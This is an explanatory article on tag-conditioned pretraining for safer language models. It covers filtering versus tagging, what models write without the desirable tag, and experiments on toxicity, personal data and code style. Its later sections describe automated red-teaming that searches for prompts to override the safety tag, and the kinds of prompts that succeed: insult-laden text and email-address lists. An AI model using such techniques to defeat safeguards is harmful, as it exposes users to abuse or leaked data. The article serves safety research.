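# What a tag-conditioned language model does when the desirable tag is missing or contradicted

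## How do control tokens mark good and bad training text?

A control token, or tag, is a special token that a developer inserts into a language model's training text to label a property of that text, such as its topic or style. In safety research, the property is usually whether the text is desirable, which might mean free of insults or people's private details. A model trained on tagged text learns to write both desirable and undesirable text, and the developer gets the desirable kind by placing the desirable tag at the start of the context. Researchers call this method conditional training. It is an alternative to deleting the undesirable text before training.

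### Pretraining and filtering

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most of a model's general knowledge comes from pretraining, the stage in which, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples to produce a "base model". The task is to predict the next token. At each position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens, training maximises

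$$\log \pi_\theta(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before token $t$. A later stage, post-training, turns the base model into something like a chat assistant.

This objective does not account for whether the text is worth imitating. In the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) traces several familiar failures to that fact. Internet text contains insults, home addresses and false claims, so a model that imitates it well will sometimes produce them.

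Developers usually deal with undesirable text by filtering it out before training. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) sorts filters for toxic text into blocklists of web addresses, lists of forbidden words, and classifiers, which are smaller models that score each text. Filtering remains common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing "not safe for work" content and scrubbing sensitive personal information from the pretraining data. Filtering has also become more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for knowledge that a developer might want to keep out. For their largest models, they measured a 7000-fold slowdown on medical text, meaning roughly that a filtered model needs 7000 times the computing power to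 match an unfiltered one there.

Some researchers prefer to keep undesirable text and label it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) argued that removing all undesirable text makes a model less capable, because high-quality text is scarce, and that less varied training data can make a model less robust and more socially biased. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that toxicity filtering made a model less able to generate toxic text, as intended, but also less able to identify it. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) argues that a model that has never seen unsafe text will handle unsafe inputs badly.

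In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0 and 25% of the total. More 4chan text made the models better at detecting toxicity but also made their raw output more toxic. The researchers then steered the models during generation by shifting their internal activations along a direction associated with toxicity. With steering, models trained on a moderate share of 4chan text produced less toxic output than models trained on none.

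Most of this evidence concerns toxicity, and it may not carry over to dangerous knowledge. A model probably needs to have seen some abuse to recognise it, but it is less obvious what a general assistant gains from weapon recipes. Rathi and Radford also found that developers could still align a filtered model on the removed domain, which is evidence against the idea that filtering leaves a model unable to handle it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined several methods in *Safety Pretraining*. They filtered some text, rewrote some of the harmful text as educational material to keep its information, and tagged harmful passages.

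### Conditional training step by step

*Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* (Rallio, 2023) compares tagging to film ratings and to the "not suitable for work" labels on web forums, which warn people about content without removing it.

Korbak and colleagues start by cutting each document into segments: sentences for prose, lines for computer code. An automatic scorer gives every segment $x^i$ a reward $R(x^i)$, higher for more desirable text, and a threshold $t$ turns the reward into one of two tags. Segments with $R(x^i) \ge t$ get the desirable tag, which the researchers named "good". All others get the undesirable tag, "bad". The tag $c^i$ goes directly in front of its segment, and the model trains on the lengthened text with the ordinary next-token objective:

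$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cond}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots, c^{|x|}, x^{|x|}),$$

where $|x|$ is the number of segments. By the chain rule of probability this equals

$$\sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \Big[ \log \pi_\theta(c^i \mid c^{<i}, x^{<i}) + \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid c^{\le i}, x^{<i}) \Big].$$

The right-hand term trains the model to predict a segment from its tag and everything before it, so the model learns a separate distribution of text for each tag. Undesirable segments count as much as desirable ones. No term lowers the probability of undesirable segments, unlike in unlikelihood training, another objective that Korbak and colleagues tried. As a side effect, the left-hand term trains the model to predict which tag comes next, so the model will write tags into its own output unless prevented.

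For comparison, Korbak and colleagues tested filtering, which drops every document whose average reward falls below a threshold. The model then makes several passes over the remaining documents until it has used the same number of training tokens. A useful article with a few nasty sentences is therefore kept or dropped as a whole. Tags on segments let the model learn the useful sentences as desirable text and the nasty ones as undesirable text. Earlier work had put control tokens on whole documents, and Korbak and colleagues found that tagging segments worked substantially better. They also left a random 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved their measure of general capability with negligible loss of alignment.

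A tag records how a scorer rated the text, and the scorer can be strict or wrong. For toxicity the scorer was Detoxify, a classifier of offensive comments, and the tuned threshold was $5.6 \times 10^{-4}$. The rewards are negative toxicity probabilities, so this positive figure only makes sense as a cut-off on the probability itself. A sentence that Detoxify rated 99.9% likely to be inoffensive would still have received the undesirable tag. For personal data and code style the threshold was zero, so one detected violation was enough. The text tagged as undesirable in these experiments may therefore include a good deal that is harmless. The same problem occurs with newer classifiers and larger collections of text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes an audit of 975 documents that a safety classifier had given its most serious rating, severely harmful. The audit confirmed 2.7% as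 severe and found 61% benign. Typical false alarms were source code, safety data sheets and spam.

At inference, Korbak and colleagues give the model a marker that opens a new document, then the desirable tag, and sample from there. Because the model has also learned to write tags, they block some of them by setting their probability to zero. For toxicity and personal data they block both the desirable and the undesirable tag, so the tag at the start is the only one in the context. This differs somewhat from training, in which nearly every sentence had its own tag, because from the second sentence onwards the model has to rely on a tag further back. For code they block only the undesirable tag, let the model write the desirable one before each new line, and delete those tags afterwards.

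### The 2023 experiments

Korbak and colleagues trained models for three tasks: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personally identifiable information such as email addresses and phone numbers, and writing Python that follows PEP8, the language's style guide. Each model used the architecture of GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The training text came from 1.95 million documents in the Pile, an open collection of text, for the first two tasks, and from 1.5 million Python files on GitHub for the third.

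The main measure was the misalignment score, which is the labelling classifier's average score over 4,096 short texts sampled from each model. Lower is better. On toxicity, the model with standard pretraining scored 0.0141 and the model with conditional training scored 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much. The worst outputs improved by a similar order of magnitude. However, Detoxify, the toxicity classifier, both labelled the training data and scored the outputs, so the scores don't reflect offensive text that Detoxify misses.

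Conditional training mostly preserved capability. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that the researchers ran after fine-tuning, the conditionally trained toxicity model averaged 71.4, against 72.1 for standard pretraining. On HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems, conditional training did worse than standard pretraining, and filtering matched or beat conditional training. Filtering also had the best misalignment score on Python style. But on personal data and on code, it had the largest penalty of any method on the researchers' main proxy for general capability, which was how closely a model's output distribution matched that of a much larger OpenAI model.

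Introducing tags early also helped. On personal data, a model trained with tags throughout pretraining scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for a model trained with tags only in the second half. Google soon used control tokens in a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining data, with good results on toxicity, according to Korbak and colleagues.

### What the scores leave open

All of these misalignment scores come from models that started with the desirable tag in place. They are evidence about one of the distributions the model has learned, and a deployed model may shift to another.

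The tag may be missing because a person who downloads the model does not know that it needs one, or because an application strips special tokens from its inputs. The model then has to continue text without a tag. Only 1% of its training sentences were untagged, and the training objective does little to constrain its output in this case.

The desirable tag may also be present but contradicted by the rest of the context. The model predicts each segment from its tag and all the preceding text, so a prompt full of abuse makes further abuse more likely even when the desirable tag comes before it. When Korbak and colleagues searched for such prompts, misalignment scores rose over successive rounds but stayed well below those of the standard model. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to confine bad behaviour to a special token, but found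 that similar prompts could bring it back even when the token was absent.

Another developer may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for their own purpose. That data will usually contain no tags. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which hold the only link between the desirable tag and desirable text, so the tag may not work even if the developer restores it afterwards.

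In each of these cases, what the model tends to do is a separate question from what it is able to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) call these propensity and capability in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. A model has a capability if it would usually succeed at the task if it tried, and its propensities are its behavioural tendencies. Their example is a model that knows how to instruct someone in developing a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's risk assessment for a coding model, also treats propensities separately from capabilities.

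Conditional training mainly changes what a model tends to write. Under the desirable tag the model seldom writes abuse, but it has still learned to predict the abusive sentences in its training data. Filtering can also reduce the model's ability to produce such text, and the 7000-fold slowdown that Rathi and Radford measured concerns ability. The difference matters more for some harms than others. Anyone can write an insult without help, so the main problem with toxicity is the model's tendency to produce it. But a model that knows how to make a weapon remains a risk even if it almost never volunteers the instructions, because someone may find a way to extract them.

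A model's tendency to misbehave and its ability to do so require different tests. A misalignment score measures the tendency under the condition the tester sampled, either with a tag or without one. To find out whether the ability survives, a tester has to try to elicit it, for example by fine-tuning the model on a small amount of harmful text and recording how quickly the behaviour returns.

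## What does the model write when no tag is supplied?

If a developer leaves out the tag, the simplest prediction is that the model will write text like its raw training corpus, with desirable and undesirable text in their original proportions. It would then behave much like a model that had standard pretraining on the same documents. The calculation behind this prediction assumes that the model has learned to write without tags, but a model that has always seen tags has had little or no training in that.

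### The mixture prediction

Suppose for simplicity that each text $x$ carries one tag. By the rules of probability, the distribution of text regardless of tag is

$$p(x) = p(\text{good})\,p(x \mid \text{good}) + p(\text{bad})\,p(x \mid \text{bad}),$$

where $p(\text{good})$ is the share of training text with the desirable tag and $p(\text{bad})$ the share with the undesirable one. The right-hand side describes a two-step procedure: pick a tag at random, as often as it occurs in the training data, then write text to match. The result has the same distribution as the original corpus, because labelling texts and then deleting the labels changes nothing. Standard pretraining teaches a model to imitate that corpus directly. So if a tagged model had learned both distributions perfectly, along with the right proportions, its untagged output would match that of a standard model.

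A prompt changes the proportions. After some preceding text $h$, the prediction becomes

$$p(x \mid h) = p(\text{good} \mid h)\,p(x \mid \text{good}, h) + p(\text{bad} \mid h)\,p(x \mid \text{bad}, h).$$

An abusive prompt makes the undesirable tag more probable and so shifts untagged output towards undesirable text, while a courteous prompt shifts it towards desirable text. The output also depends on how common each tag is in the training data. If only 5% of training texts have the desirable tag, a prompt has to be 19 times as likely under that tag as under the other for the two tags to be equally probable.

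The output also depends on whether the model can write tags itself. Given only the marker that opens a document, the 2023 models of Korbak and colleagues would usually write a tag and then text to match, which is the two-step procedure above. If the sampling software blocks both tags, as it did in the toxicity and personal-data tests, the model has to start with ordinary text, which it was trained to do only on sentences that had no tag.

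### One untagged sentence in a hundred

Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of training sentences untagged, which improved results on their measure of general capability. That measure depended on the probability that a model gave to text from GPT-3, a larger OpenAI model. They conjectured that this text, which contains no tags, would look unfamiliar to a model whose training sentences were all tagged. But even for this measure they put the desirable tag in front of each GPT-3 text, so the result doesn't show how the model behaves with no tag.

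The untagged training sentences affect what the model writes when no tag is supplied. Because these sentences were chosen at random, they contain desirable and undesirable text in the same proportions as the whole corpus. A missing tag therefore gives no information about quality, and the best prediction for an untagged sentence is the mixture. If every sentence had carried a tag, the model would have had no training on untagged text, and the mixture formula would predict its output poorly.

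About 33 million of the 3.32 billion training tokens, or 1%, were in untagged sentences, but most of those sentences followed tagged ones. If each sentence had an independent 1% chance of losing its tag, only about 19,500 of the 1.95 million documents in the toxicity and personal-data experiments would have begun with an untagged sentence. Two untagged sentences in a row would occur about once in 10,000 pairs. The model would therefore almost never have seen a page with no tags at all, which is what an application produces if it strips the tags and blocks the model from writing new ones.

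The model may well generalise from isolated untagged sentences to whole untagged pages, since both have the same grammar and subject matter. A misalignment score for untagged sampling would settle the matter, but Korbak and colleagues do not report one.

### How bad is the undesirable mode?

The mixture formula also allows a rough estimate of what the model writes under the undesirable tag. If $q$ is the share of text with the desirable tag, the average scores satisfy

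$$s_{\text{mix}} = q\,s_{\text{good}} + (1-q)\,s_{\text{bad}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s_{\text{bad}} = \frac{s_{\text{mix}} - q\,s_{\text{good}}}{1-q}.$$

The standard model's toxicity score of 0.0141 can stand in for the mixture, and the score under the desirable tag was 0.0011. For $q$, one of the researchers later said in an online discussion that they had chosen risk-averse thresholds and used the desirable tag for only about the safest 5% of sentences. That gives

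$$s_{\text{bad}} = \frac{0.0141 - 0.05 \times 0.0011}{0.95} \approx 0.0148.$$

The undesirable mode would thus be about 5% more toxic than the raw corpus. With 95% of all sentences in it, it more or less is the raw corpus. If 95% of sentences had received the desirable tag instead, and the two known scores had stayed the same, the estimate would be

$$s_{\text{bad}} = \frac{0.0141 - 0.95 \times 0.0011}{0.05} \approx 0.26,$$

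about 18 times the raw corpus.

These figures are illustrative. In reality the scores would change, because a looser threshold would let more offensive sentences into the desirable mode. The calculation also treats each sampled text as having one tag, and ignores the sampling settings. But it shows that the threshold determines what counts as "bad". A strict threshold puts the undesirable tag on nearly everything on the internet, so asking for that tag does little harm beyond removing the protection of the desirable one. If the threshold is loose, the undesirable tag covers only a small amount of really abusive text, which gives the model a compact label for it. Untagged output should score 0.0141 in either case.

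In the same discussion, a reader asked what the models produced under the undesirable tag. The researcher replied that they tended to write toxic text, though not always, given the threshold. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with the estimated average score of 0.0148. Scores run from 0 to 1, so at that average at most 3% of texts could score 0.5 or higher. Perhaps the researcher meant that toxic text was noticeably more common than under the desirable tag, or perhaps the undesirable tag makes the model's text more abusive than the proportions imply. The reply included no measurements. The researcher also acknowledged that the team had not systematically studied how capabilities differ between the two modes.

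The 5% figure also matters for untagged sampling if the model is free to write its own tags. Korbak and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a set share of the total probability, in their case 90%. If tags are as frequent at the start of a document as elsewhere, the undesirable tag has a probability of about $0.99 \times 0.95 = 0.94$ there, so it is the only token kept. The model would then open every untagged document with the undesirable tag. With the proportions reversed, it would open every document with the desirable tag, and forgetting to supply the tag would appear harmless.

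A developer can also block only the undesirable tag, or delete it from the vocabulary before release, as a reader suggested in that discussion. At the start of a document, this leaves the desirable tag with a probability of about 0.05 and untagged text with 0.01, so the model would generate the desirable tag roughly five times in six, before any truncation by the sampler. This safeguard is simple, but it fails if the software also blocks the desirable tag. The model's weights still contain what it learned from undesirable text, and this can affect untagged output even without the undesirable tag.

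### Measurements of toxicity without the tag

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA tested this directly in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023). They labelled toxic and non-toxic training text, then generated text from the models with and without the label. They divided their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, counting scores of at least 0.5 as toxic and scores below 0.1 as non-toxic. One version used a rounded toxicity score as the label, such as "toxicity: 0.1". The other used a short instruction or description in English, such as "This is a non-toxic post." These labels are ordinary words at the top of a long sample, whereas Korbak and colleagues put special tokens on single sentences, but the training principle is the same.

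The researchers deliberately left much of the text unlabelled. They labelled 90% of the toxic samples in both versions, and 50% of the non-toxic samples in the score version or 90% in the instruction version. They did not label samples that fell between toxic and non-toxic. About 79% of samples in the score version and 65% in the instruction version therefore had no label, so these models had a lot of training in writing without one.

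Each model wrote 25 continuations for each of about 100,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings. The toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations is toxic. For comparison, the researchers also trained standard models and filtered models. For the filtered models, they replaced the toxic training samples with non-toxic ones to keep the amount of data equal.

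| Training, and label at sampling | 357M parameters, 96M samples | 357M, 150M samples | 1.3B, 96M samples | 1.3B, 150M samples | 8.3B, 150M samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Filtered | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Scores, no label | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.34 | – |
| Instructions, no label | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Scores, non-toxic label | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | – |
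| Instructions, non-toxic label | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

With the non-toxic label, toxicity probability fell by half or more. Without it, about three-quarters to nine-tenths of that improvement disappeared. Unlabelled output was close to that of a standard model, which fits the mixture prediction fairly well, and was more toxic than a filtered model's output in every configuration. The largest model, with 8.3 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, so scaling to that size did not remove the dependence on the label.

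Unlabelled output was still 5% to 13% less toxic than the standard model's, probably because the unlabelled training text was less toxic than the corpus as a whole. Toxic samples made up 4.14% of the corpus, but most of them had a label, so they made up only about 0.6% of the unlabelled text in the instruction version and 0.5% in the score version. A model's unlabelled output should resemble the unlabelled text it was trained on. The 2023 models of Korbak and colleagues get no such benefit because their untagged training sentences were chosen at random.

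The instruction version also had labels on most of its cleanest text, which may be why its output without the label was usually a little more toxic than the score version's. When Prabhumoye and colleagues labelled only 11% of the non-toxic samples in the instruction version, toxicity without the label fell in three of four configurations. A similar change to the score version raised it in the one configuration they tried. All these differences are a few hundredths at most, so they are weak evidence about the cause.

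The researchers warned that the toxic label would produce toxic text, but they sampled only with the non-toxic label or no label.

Google's PaLM 2 had control tokens in only a fraction of its pretraining data, and Korbak and colleagues give no figure for its output without a control token. If the rest of the data was untagged, the model had ample training in generating text without a tag. The results of Prabhumoye and colleagues suggest that its untagged output should then be fluent but close to the standard level of toxicity.

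### When training contains no untagged text

Without labels, the instruction models of Prabhumoye and colleagues scored within about one percentage point of the standard models on five language benchmarks. An experiment with web addresses suggests that this depended on the large share of unlabelled training text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the address of the source website in front of each training document. They trained 1.6-billion-parameter models on 160 billion tokens and tested them on ten question-answering and reasoning tasks with no address in the prompt.

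A standard model averaged 55.7, while a model that had seen an address on every training document averaged 50.3. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the score fell from 42.7 to 28.8. When 10% of the training documents had no address, the average recovered to 56.4, slightly above the standard model's. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a gap of more than five points is probably too large to be noise.

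This experiment measures capability, not harm, but it shows that the mixture prediction can fail badly for tagged models that have never trained without a label. The always-labelled model had learned from the same documents as the standard model, so the mixture of its distributions should have been just as good at the tasks. In this case the model could not supply its own label, because Gao and colleagues left the addresses out of the training objective. In the 2023 models, 1% of sentences were untagged, which falls between the 0% and 10% that Gao and colleagues tested, and it is unclear which it resembles more.

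Their final method ends training on untagged text. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the resulting model scored 60.9 with the address of a trivia site, 54.7 with no address and 53.6 with 4chan's address. The score with no address also fell between the other two on the three other tasks they compared. A mixture would give such intermediate scores, though on CommonsenseQA the score with no address was much closer to the 4chan score. They also found that toxic output was several times less likely with Wikipedia's address than with no address.

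### Inferring the missing label from the prompt

Without a tag, the model must infer from the prompt what kind of text to continue. Training with tags may make it worse at this, because the tag normally provides that information. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* with artificial languages, where they could control exactly what each label meant.

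The researchers generated sequences with context-free grammars. Each grammar starts from one symbol and, in each of five rounds, replaces every symbol with two or three others. Each round uses one of two fixed sets of rules, so there are $2^5 = 32$ possible grammars, and five binary labels identify the one behind each sequence. The researchers trained small language models with the first 0, 1, 3 or 5 of these labels at the start of the sequence. In half of the training sequences, they replaced all the labels with blanks.

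At test time every label was blank. The researchers gave each model the opening tokens of a sequence and checked whether it could finish the sequence grammatically. The table shows the share of completions that were correct.

| Labels in training | 1-token prompt | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
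| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

With a five-token prompt, the models trained with three or five labels almost always failed, while the model trained without labels succeeded four times in five. With ten tokens, the gap had mostly closed. With 25 tokens, the models trained with labels did as well as the one trained without, or somewhat better.

To find out why, Higuchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the labels off the models' internal activations. On five-token prompts, the classifiers did about as well as chance for models that had trained with three or five labels, so these models had apparently not worked out which grammar they were in. The difference largely disappeared at 50 or 100 tokens. The researchers explain this with the same decomposition as the mixture formula. For a prompt $x$, a continuation $y$ and labels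 $j$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, j).$$

To continue a prompt well without a tag, a model must infer the labels from the prompt, $p(j \mid x)$, and continue the text given those labels, $p(y \mid x, j)$. Training with labels makes the second step easier to learn but gives the model less training on the first. A long prompt makes the labels easy enough to infer that this no longer matters.

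The usual measure of training success, next-token prediction loss, did not reveal this weakness. Without labels at test time, all four models had practically the same loss, even at the positions where their completions differed so much. One reason may be that a completion counts as wrong if it breaks the grammar anywhere, while the loss is an average over many tokens. A normal loss therefore doesn't show that a tagged model behaves well without its tag, and a developer has to sample from the model without the tag to find out.

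The results for the shortest prompts may be unreliable. The one-token score of 0.20 has a spread of 0.40 across repeated trials. If that is a standard deviation, it is the largest possible for a score with that average, so each trial was either entirely right or entirely wrong. The models probably produced very few distinct completions from so little text, so a few errors could determine the whole score.

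A tag for desirable or undesirable text is also a single binary label, and the model trained with one label handled five-token prompts well. An ordinary safety tag might therefore do little damage to the model's ability to judge a prompt. But half of the grammar models' training data had no labels, compared with 1% in the 2023 experiments, and a sentence's desirability is much less clear-cut than a choice between two sets of rules.

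If a tagged model has trouble judging short prompts, a brief, polite question would do little to shift it towards desirable text. Its output would stay close to the proportions in its training data, and at a 5% threshold that data is overwhelmingly undesirable. A longer prompt would give the model more evidence, making desirable text more likely if the prompt is courteous and less likely if it is abusive.

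## Can hostile context override a desirable tag?

When a developer supplies the desirable tag, the model should no longer have to guess from the prompt what kind of text it is continuing. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues this using an imagined corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a source tag, a model infers the source from the context, so whoever writes the context controls the inference, and a few Reddit-like sentences can make the model write like Reddit.

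By the same reasoning, a desirable tag should protect against an abusive prompt. But this only works if the model has learned what to write when the tag and the prompt disagree. Korbak and colleagues' 2023 models had no training on the most important kind of disagreement.

### Why the tag and the prompt conflict

In those experiments, each tag described the segment directly after it, so a desirable tag never came before a segment that the scorer had rated undesirable. At inference, the desirable tag comes first, then the prompt, then the model's reply. If the prompt is abusive, the desirable tag is followed by abuse, a sequence that never occurred in training.

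Abusive text has practically zero probability under the desirable tag, so almost any continuation of it would fit the training data equally well. The model might generalise as if the tag were a standing instruction to write cleanly, or as if the abusive text showed that the tag was wrong.

Real documents mix clean and abusive sentences, so in training an abusive sentence with the undesirable tag can precede a clean sentence with the desirable one. Putting the desirable tag after the prompt would therefore keep the context closer to the training data, but Korbak and colleagues put it before the prompt when they attacked their models. The tag and the prompt also conflict less if the prompt is the inoffensive first half of a sentence that often ends badly. Training sentences with the desirable tag stayed clean to the end, so the model has learned to finish such sentences cleanly.

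Korbak and colleagues' procedure may have another weakness, although this is an inference they did not test. When they blocked all tags after the first, as they did for toxicity and personal data without a prompt, every later sentence was in effect untagged. The first tag still gave some indication of those sentences' quality, because clean sentences tend to appear near each other, but it did not label them directly. Without a prompt this seems to have done little harm, perhaps because each clean sentence made the next more likely to be clean. A hostile prompt removes this effect because the model starts from text that isn't clean. The code task avoids the problem because the model could write a new desirable tag before each line.

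### A worked example

In his thesis, Korbak treats alignment as Bayesian inference, in which the pretrained model is the prior and human preferences are the evidence. Similar arithmetic can illustrate the conflict between a tag and a prompt. Let "bad" mean that the next segment is undesirable, let $h$ be the hostile context, and let $g$ be a desirable tag at the start. Then

$$\frac{p(\text{bad}\mid h,g)}{p(\text{good}\mid h,g)} = \frac{p(\text{bad})}{p(\text{good})} \times \frac{p(h\mid \text{bad})}{p(h\mid \text{good})} \times \frac{p(g\mid \text{bad})}{p(g\mid \text{good})}.$$

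Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of segments are undesirable and that this context is 30 times as likely before an undesirable segment as before a desirable one. Without the tag, the odds that the next segment is undesirable are $\tfrac{1}{9} \times 30 \approx 3.3$, or a probability of about 77%. If the desirable tag divides those odds by 50, they fall to about 0.067, or a probability of about 6%.

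The tag outweighs the hostile context in this example, but a 6% chance of an undesirable segment is not negligible. If segments were independent, a ten-segment reply would contain at least one undesirable segment nearly half the time. More hostile context could also override the tag. A second, equally hostile passage that counted as separate evidence would multiply the odds of an undesirable segment by another 30, raising the probability to 67%.

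The example assumes that the tag and the context are independent evidence once the quality of the next segment is known. This is doubtful, because a desirable tag directly before abuse never occurred in training. The example also assumes that the model weighs evidence as an ideal reasoner would. The factor of 50 only makes sense for a tag some distance back, because every training segment with a desirable tag was desirable, so a tag directly before the next segment would make it certain that the segment is desirable.

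The base rate matters too. At the strict 2023 toxicity threshold, about 95% of sentences counted as undesirable, and the same two factors would give the undesirable mode a probability of 92%. But most of that "undesirable" text was harmless, so a high probability of that mode would not mean abuse was likely.

### Tests with fixed prompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) directly tested a non-toxic tag against toxic prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They further trained GPT-2, a pretrained OpenAI model, on about 150,000 documents, a random sample of which began with a toxic or non-toxic tag. They then put the non-toxic tag before each prompt and measured the toxicity probability over 25 continuations. For comparison, they also trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic documents alone.

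| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Further training with tags | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The tag cut this probability by about a fifth with no prompt but by only about a twentieth with toxic prompts, which suggests that hostile context overrode it. However, the tag lowered the average score of the most toxic continuation by the same 0.02 in all three conditions, so it was weak even without a hostile prompt. This may be because the tag came late in training and marked whole documents.

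The NVIDIA models of Prabhumoye and colleagues had labels throughout pretraining and did much better on the same prompts. With the non-toxic label, their instruction models of up to 1.3 billion parameters had an overall toxicity probability as low as 0.14. This figure combines toxic and non-toxic prompts, but it still limits how high the failure rate on toxic prompts could be. Gehman and colleagues classed about 22% of the prompts as toxic. Even if every failure came from those prompts, the label would have failed on $0.14 / 0.22 \approx 64\%$ of them. For at least a third of the toxic prompts, then, the model produced nothing toxic in 25 attempts. But these prompts were fixed in advance, and an attacker could search for ones that defeat the label.

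### The 2023 red-teaming experiment

Korbak and colleagues automated that search, which is known as red-teaming. They used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that follows written instructions, as the adversary. For toxicity, the search began with a pool of prompts from an especially difficult part of the RealToxicityPrompts set. The researchers wrote the starting prompts for personal data and Python style by hand.

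In each round, they sampled 512 completions for every new prompt and averaged the misalignment scores. They then drew four prompts from the pool, favouring those with high scores. For toxicity, a prompt that scored 0.2 higher than another was about seven times as likely to be drawn. They gave InstructGPT the four prompts as examples, instructed it to write more text likely to cause the same failure, and added its 20 outputs to the pool. They ran ten rounds per trial and ten trials for each model and task.

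The tagged model received the desirable tag, then the prompt. In this experiment, the researchers blocked only the undesirable tag, so the model could write new desirable tags between sentences. The results may therefore understate the effect of hostile context when software blocks both tags.

Conditional training resisted hostile context well. After ten rounds, its average scores across the whole pool were up to an order of magnitude lower than those of standard training on toxicity and personal data. Filtering was similarly robust. Introducing tags early also helped. On personal data, the model with tags throughout pretraining took ten rounds to rise to the score that a model with tags only in fine-tuning reached after one.

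However, scores kept rising over further rounds without a clear plateau, so ten rounds do not show how bad the tagged model can get. The researchers had also tuned the adversary's settings to get the highest scores from the standard model. An adversary tuned against the tagged model might have gotten higher scores from it.

For each model, the appendix lists the most effective attack prompts that the search found, along with the average score of the responses.

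| Task | Unit of the score | Standard training | Conditional training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Probability of toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal data | Detected items per character | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Python style | Violations per character | 0.41 | 0.71 |

The tagged model's worst-case toxicity score was far lower than the standard model's, but at 0.16 it was about 145 times the tagged model's unprompted score of 0.0011. It was also about 11 times the standard model's unprompted score of 0.0141, so a hostile enough prompt can make a tagged model more toxic than a standard model with no prompt. The three prompts most effective at eliciting toxicity all contained an insult or broke off in the middle of one, which fits the idea that the tag is weakest when the text after it is already abusive.

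The tagged model did worse than the standard model on personal data. It scored 0.058, or about one detected item every 17 characters, compared with one every 28 for the standard model. The prompts responsible were lists of placeholder email addresses, and the model probably continued the pattern. The detector counts invented addresses the same as real ones, though they expose nobody. The result suggests that a strong pattern in the context can override the tag, but it is weak evidence that the model leaked anyone's data.

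The Python scores are harder to interpret because Korbak and colleagues scored the prompt together with the response. A prompt that packs several style violations into a few characters raises the score whatever the model writes. The figure of 0.71 may therefore reflect the adversary's code as much as the model's.

The averages and the worst cases can lead to different conclusions because a single very effective prompt hardly changes the average but determines the maximum. Each search added about 200 outputs to the pool, and most of these may have had little effect on the tagged model. Each search was also guided by whatever had worked on that particular model, and the worst result found is only a lower bound on the true worst case. The email lists might have worked just as well on the standard model, but Korbak and colleagues do not report trying them there. The personal-data result therefore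 doesn't establish that tagging made the worst case worse. It does show that a low average is poor protection against an attacker, who can reuse one successful prompt indefinitely.

### A larger model with a separate control channel

Castillo and colleagues trained MANCELLE-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, compared with 124 million for the 2023 models. It extends conditional training from two tags to 844 labels for the meaning of the upcoming text. A separate encoder processes the labels. The part of the model that generates text can use the encoder's output, but the text cannot change that output. Each segment has its own labels during both training and generation, so the labels do not get further from the text they describe as the text grows.

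They also changed the training data to make the model rely more on the labels. Their theory explains why this might help. If $C$ is the context, $Y$ the next segment and $F$ its labels, then the most that a model can gain by reading the labels is

$$I(Y;F\mid C) = H(Y\mid C) - H(Y\mid C,F),$$

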